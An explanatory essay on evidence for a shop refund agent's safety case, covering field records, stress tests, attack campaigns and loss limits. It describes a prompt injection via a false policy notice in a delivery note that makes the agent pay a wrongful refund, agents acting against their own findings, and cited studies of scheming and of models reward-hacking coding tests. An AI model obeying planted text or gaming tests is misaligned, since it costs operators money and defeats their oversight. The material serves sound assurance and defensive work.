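A shop's AI agent reads customers' requests, looks up their orders and pays refunds. It has completed 50,000 tasks in 100 days without a recorded failure, and the managers want to know whether they can call it robust. They have several kinds of evidence that each support a different conclusion, so they need a way to combine them.

### Safety cases

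Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power justify safety claims with a *safety case*. AISI uses the term for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a specific setting. The argument consists of a claim, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also include *defeaters*, which are reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a wrongful refund in the logs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a monitor that misses half of all wrongful refunds. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater with more evidence or weaken the claim.

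Evidence can justify calling an agent robust only if the claim is specific enough to test. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. The outside reviewers had to choose their own threshold for harm before they could assess the argument.

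Safety cases are also harder to build for agents than for aircraft. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and people who manage each change, and that AI agents can violate all three assumptions. Operators may also lack part of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write its product code. The paper notes that AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases for the underlying models, so the company has to rely on tests of its whole agent.

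### The claim

For the refund agent, a failure is a payment that the shop's written policy doesn't allow, given the facts in the shop's own records. If a customer lies convincingly about a broken vase, that isn't a failure under this definition. The claim has four parts:

1. In ordinary use, at most 2 tasks in 10,000 end in a wrongful refund.
2. Under each of six named kinds of stress, at most 3% of runs do.
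3. Three skilled attackers can't obtain a wrongful refund in two weeks.
4. Wrongful refunds can't cost more than $30,000 before staff can stop them.

### What the 50,000 tasks support

The monitor detected no failures in 50,000 tasks. If it caught every failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6 per 10,000 tasks. But it caught only 120 of 200 planted failures, so its recall could be as low as 54%. Correcting for that raises the bound to about 1.1 per 10,000, which is low enough to support the first part of the claim. The bound would still have been low enough with one detected failure (1.8 per 10,000), but not with two (2.3 per 10,000).

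That calculation treats the tasks as independent. If they came from 5,000 customers with ten requests each, and each customer's requests always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 11 in 10,000 and the first part would be unsupported. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a real example. A telecom company's simulated customer service agent never broke a particular rule in 456 runs, but these were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The upper bound on the rate of violations is 2.6% if each task counts once, and 0.66% if every run does.

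Real failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones. The telecom benchmark's own scoring passed 225 of the 456 runs. Huang then added a rule checker, a check on whether the agent's findings supported its actions, and a trained monitor. Together they flagged 176 of those 225 runs. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, but in 22 of the runs the agent broke policy by restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended.

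In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, said so, and then sold the customer more data for $2. This broke none of the rules that Huang counted. A refund agent could likewise stay within every limit and still pay a refund that its own findings don't justify. The shop's auditors should compare the agent's reasons with its actions in a random sample of tasks.

### What the stress tests support

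The shop runs 300 tests of each kind of stress, and takes the frequencies from its logs:

| Stress | Share of ordinary tasks | Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup returns nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Refund tool times out after paying | 1 in 2,000 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Order record is out of date | 1 in 5,000 | 300 | 9 | 5.2% |
| Refund policy appears in a new format | None so far | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
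| Customer threatens legal action | 1 in 500 | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Request is vague or misspelled | 1 in 20 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Five of the six are within the 3% limit. (Six separate 95% bounds guarantee only 70% confidence that all of them hold. If the shop recalculates each at 99.2% to get 95% overall, the highest of the five rises to 2.3%.)

The exception is out-of-date records, which can show an order as unrefunded when the shop has already paid, leading the agent to pay again. This failure was unlikely to show up in the field because only about ten of the 50,000 tasks would have involved an out-of-date record. An agent that fails on 3% of such tasks has a 74% chance of completing ten without a failure.

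The table can also be used to estimate how often rare failures occur. If a condition arises in 1 task in 5,000 and the agent fails in 3% of those tasks, it issues 6 double refunds per million tasks, or about one a year at 500 tasks a day. The single failure under legal threats adds about 7 per million. The total of 13 per million covers only the conditions the shop tested, so it is closer to a minimum for the overall rate than a maximum. Huang identifies a similar limit in a method that resamples partial runs. The method guarantees a lower bound on the failure rate, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

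The shop fixes the problem with an ordinary program that checks the payment system's live records and refuses a second refund on the same order. In 300 new tests with out-of-date records, the agent makes no wrongful payments. These tests also cover what the agent does after a refusal, such as offering store credit instead.

Strictly, the agent and the program together are a new system, and Huang doesn't count evidence about one system towards a claim about another unless something links the two. The shop establishes that link by running the program on the logs of all 50,000 tasks and finding no payment that the program would have refused. Those tasks would have gone the same way with the program in place, so the field record still counts as evidence about the new system.

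### What the attacks support

The shop hires two teams of three testers. They work separately for two weeks, with up to 5,000 attempts each. They know the defences, see every tool call, and can pose as customers or plant text in anything the agent reads.

The first team fails, but on attempt 3,400 the second team puts a false policy notice in a delivery note, and the agent refunds a final-sale item. The method works in 14 of 20 repeats, so the third part of the claim is false.

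If the shop had used only the first team, it would have seen 5,000 failed attempts and might have considered the agent secure. That evidence would have been weak because, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a campaign in which testers base each attempt on the last is a single trial. A second trial requires different people starting from scratch.

Kaur also asks how often an attack campaign would succeed against an unsafe agent and how often against an acceptable one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a failed campaign divides the odds that the agent is unsafe by 9. If they are 90% and 85%, it divides those odds by only 1.5. The rate for an unsafe agent has to come from attacks on a target with a known weakness.

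The shop could make its program refuse refunds on final-sale items too, which would stop this attack. But some refunds depend on judgement, such as whether a photo shows real damage, and attackers would probably try those next. So the third part stays unsupported until new teams have attacked the revised agent.

### What limits the loss

Refunds above $200 need a person's approval, and the payment system caps the agent's refunds at $15,000 a day. The agent can't change either limit. Ordinary refunds come to about $9,000 a day. Each morning, staff check the previous day's refunds against the orders. A fault could use up one day's limit and most of the next before they can stop it, so the maximum loss is about $30,000. An attacker using the second team's method would need roughly 107 attempts to reach the daily limit.

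The evidence for this part is mainly the program itself, which is short enough for an engineer to read in full. The program must add each payment to the total before making it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a cumulative budget for the damage an agent can do, also updates the total before each action. If the program updated the total only after paying, a hundred copies of the agent could each find room for one more refund at the same moment and together exceed the limit. The shop tests this with 1,000 simultaneous requests, and the total stays within the limit.

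### The verdict

Huang sorts requirements into those that the evidence establishes, those that some method addresses without establishing them, and those that no method addresses. The shop's results fit the same categories:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 failures in 10,000 ordinary tasks | 50,000 tasks, corrected for the monitor's recall | Established for the current mix of tasks |
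| At most 3% under each kind of stress | 300 runs of each, with new runs after the fix | Established |
| No wrongful refund in a two-week attack | Two campaigns, one of which succeeded | Addressed but not established |
| At most $30,000 lost | Inspection and tests of the payment limit | Established if every payment counts towards the limit |
| Outside the claim: several kinds of stress at once | None | Unaddressed |

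The shop can call its agent robust to the six kinds of stress it tested, but not to attacks. The shop can reasonably keep using the agent if it could absorb a $30,000 loss.

That verdict could be overturned if a tester persuaded the agent to send even one gift card through a tool for goodwill gestures and the payment system didn't count it towards the daily limit. The shop accepted the agent's weakness to attack only because the loss had a maximum, and that maximum would now be unknown. One wrongful refund in ordinary use would not overturn the verdict, because the first part of the claim allows for a few.

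### Which evidence deserves the most weight?

People who trust the field record most argue that only ordinary use is representative. Kaur's formal version of this argument is that a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test cases to real ones. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The best reply is that a field record represents only past conditions. The shop's field record included about ten out-of-date order records and perhaps no competent attacker, and either number could rise within a day.

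Others would give priority to stress tests and attacks. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends repeated and varied runs like those in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study. Its example is an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, an inconsistency that a single run could not reveal. Such tests can find a weakness before it causes any losses. But a 3% failure rate on tasks with out-of-date records means one double refund a year if 1 task in 5,000 involves such records, and about three a day if 1 in 5 does. The shop can learn how common those tasks are only from logs of the agent's use.

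A third group thinks that no amount of testing is enough when the potential harm is severe, and that operators must design the system to limit the damage. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models have no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data. He recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

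Singapore's government gives similar advice in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it. The framework describes a company, Dayos, that sorts IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

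Kaur's figures support this position for very rare failures. About 139,000 independent tests without a failure would only halve the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000. Damage can also happen faster than people can respond. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

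The best reply is that limits also need testing, as the gift card shows, and that they have drawbacks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) acknowledges that tighter containment makes an agent less capable. The shop's $15,000 limit might block legitimate refunds in the week after Christmas. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a system's state before any destructive action so that it can be restored, but concedes that this can't undo a sent email or a change in another company's system. A safeguard that only refuses actions also can't make an agent pay a refund that it wrongly denies.

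The third position is the most convincing for losses the shop couldn't absorb. Neither 50,000 tasks nor 10,000 attempted attacks would justify letting this agent pay out unlimited sums. The failure rate still matters below the limit, because at 2 failures in 10,000 tasks and $200 each, wrongful refunds would cost about $7,300 a year.

### When the stress tests become a target

Once even honest developers know that an agent must pass a set of stress tests, they may tune it to those tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how repeated testing and adjustment can fit a system to a benchmark even if nobody trains it on the questions.

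Suppose all the out-of-date records in the shop's tests had old dates on them. The developers could have told the agent to check the payment system whenever a record was more than a day old. The agent would then have passed all 300 tests, but it would still have paid twice when an out-of-date record carried today's date.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones to test models that screen for harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the published prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so prior exposure to the published ones may explain only part of the drop.

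Training against a test can also fix a failure only in situations that resemble the test. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat in coding environments. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in tasks where they acted as agents.

Fresh tests are the most direct remedy. The shop can keep some cases from its developers and write new ones from recent logs. To check whether the new cases are simply harder, it can run an older version of the agent on both sets:

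| Version | Failures in 300 old cases | Failures in 300 fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 | 10 |
| After the change | 0 | 8 |

The older version did about equally badly on both sets, so the sets are similarly difficult. The newer version improved mostly on the cases its developers had seen. Once developers learn the results on a fresh set, it is no longer fresh, so the shop needs a new set for each major decision.

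Outside evaluators have less reason to choose easy tests, and they may question assumptions that staff share. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case challenged its premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, citing Knight Capital as a counterexample. The six reviewers spent about four person-months in total, but they had little contact with the company and no model of the system, so they could examine the argument more thoroughly than the system itself.

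Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, recommends that independent bodies keep controlled test sets. That would help only if they replaced the cases regularly, since suppliers could gradually tune their agents to a fixed set even without seeing it. For the shop, a few days of outside work on the payment limit would probably be more useful than a long review of the whole case, because the verdict depends heavily on that limit.

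### Changes that require new tests

A safety case applies to one configuration. Huang's definition of a deployment includes the model, its instructions, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the users and their tasks, and a change to any of these can change the agent's behaviour. For the refund agent, the main changes would be:

| Change | Evidence it weakens | What to test first |
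|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Field record, stress tests and attacks | All six kinds of stress with fresh cases, then a new attack campaign |
| New or updated tool | Stress tests and the payment limit | Faults in that tool, and whether its payments count towards the limit |
| Wider permissions | Attacks and the maximum loss | The most damaging action the agent can now take |
| New users or kinds of request | Field record | A separate count of tasks and failures for the new group |

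The shop may not know when the model has changed, because outside suppliers can update models without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). The Princeton researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals, partly because newer models aren't always more reliable. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that the case list its owners and the conditions that would invalidate it.

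*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) suggests reducing an agent's permissions when the evidence weakens and restoring them when the evidence strengthens again. For example, the shop could keep the agent running after a model update but require approval for refunds above $50 instead of $200.

At 500 tasks a day and with the same monitor, the new version would need about eight weeks without a detected failure to support the first part of the claim again. If the supplier updates the model more often than every eight weeks, no version will have a long enough record on its own.
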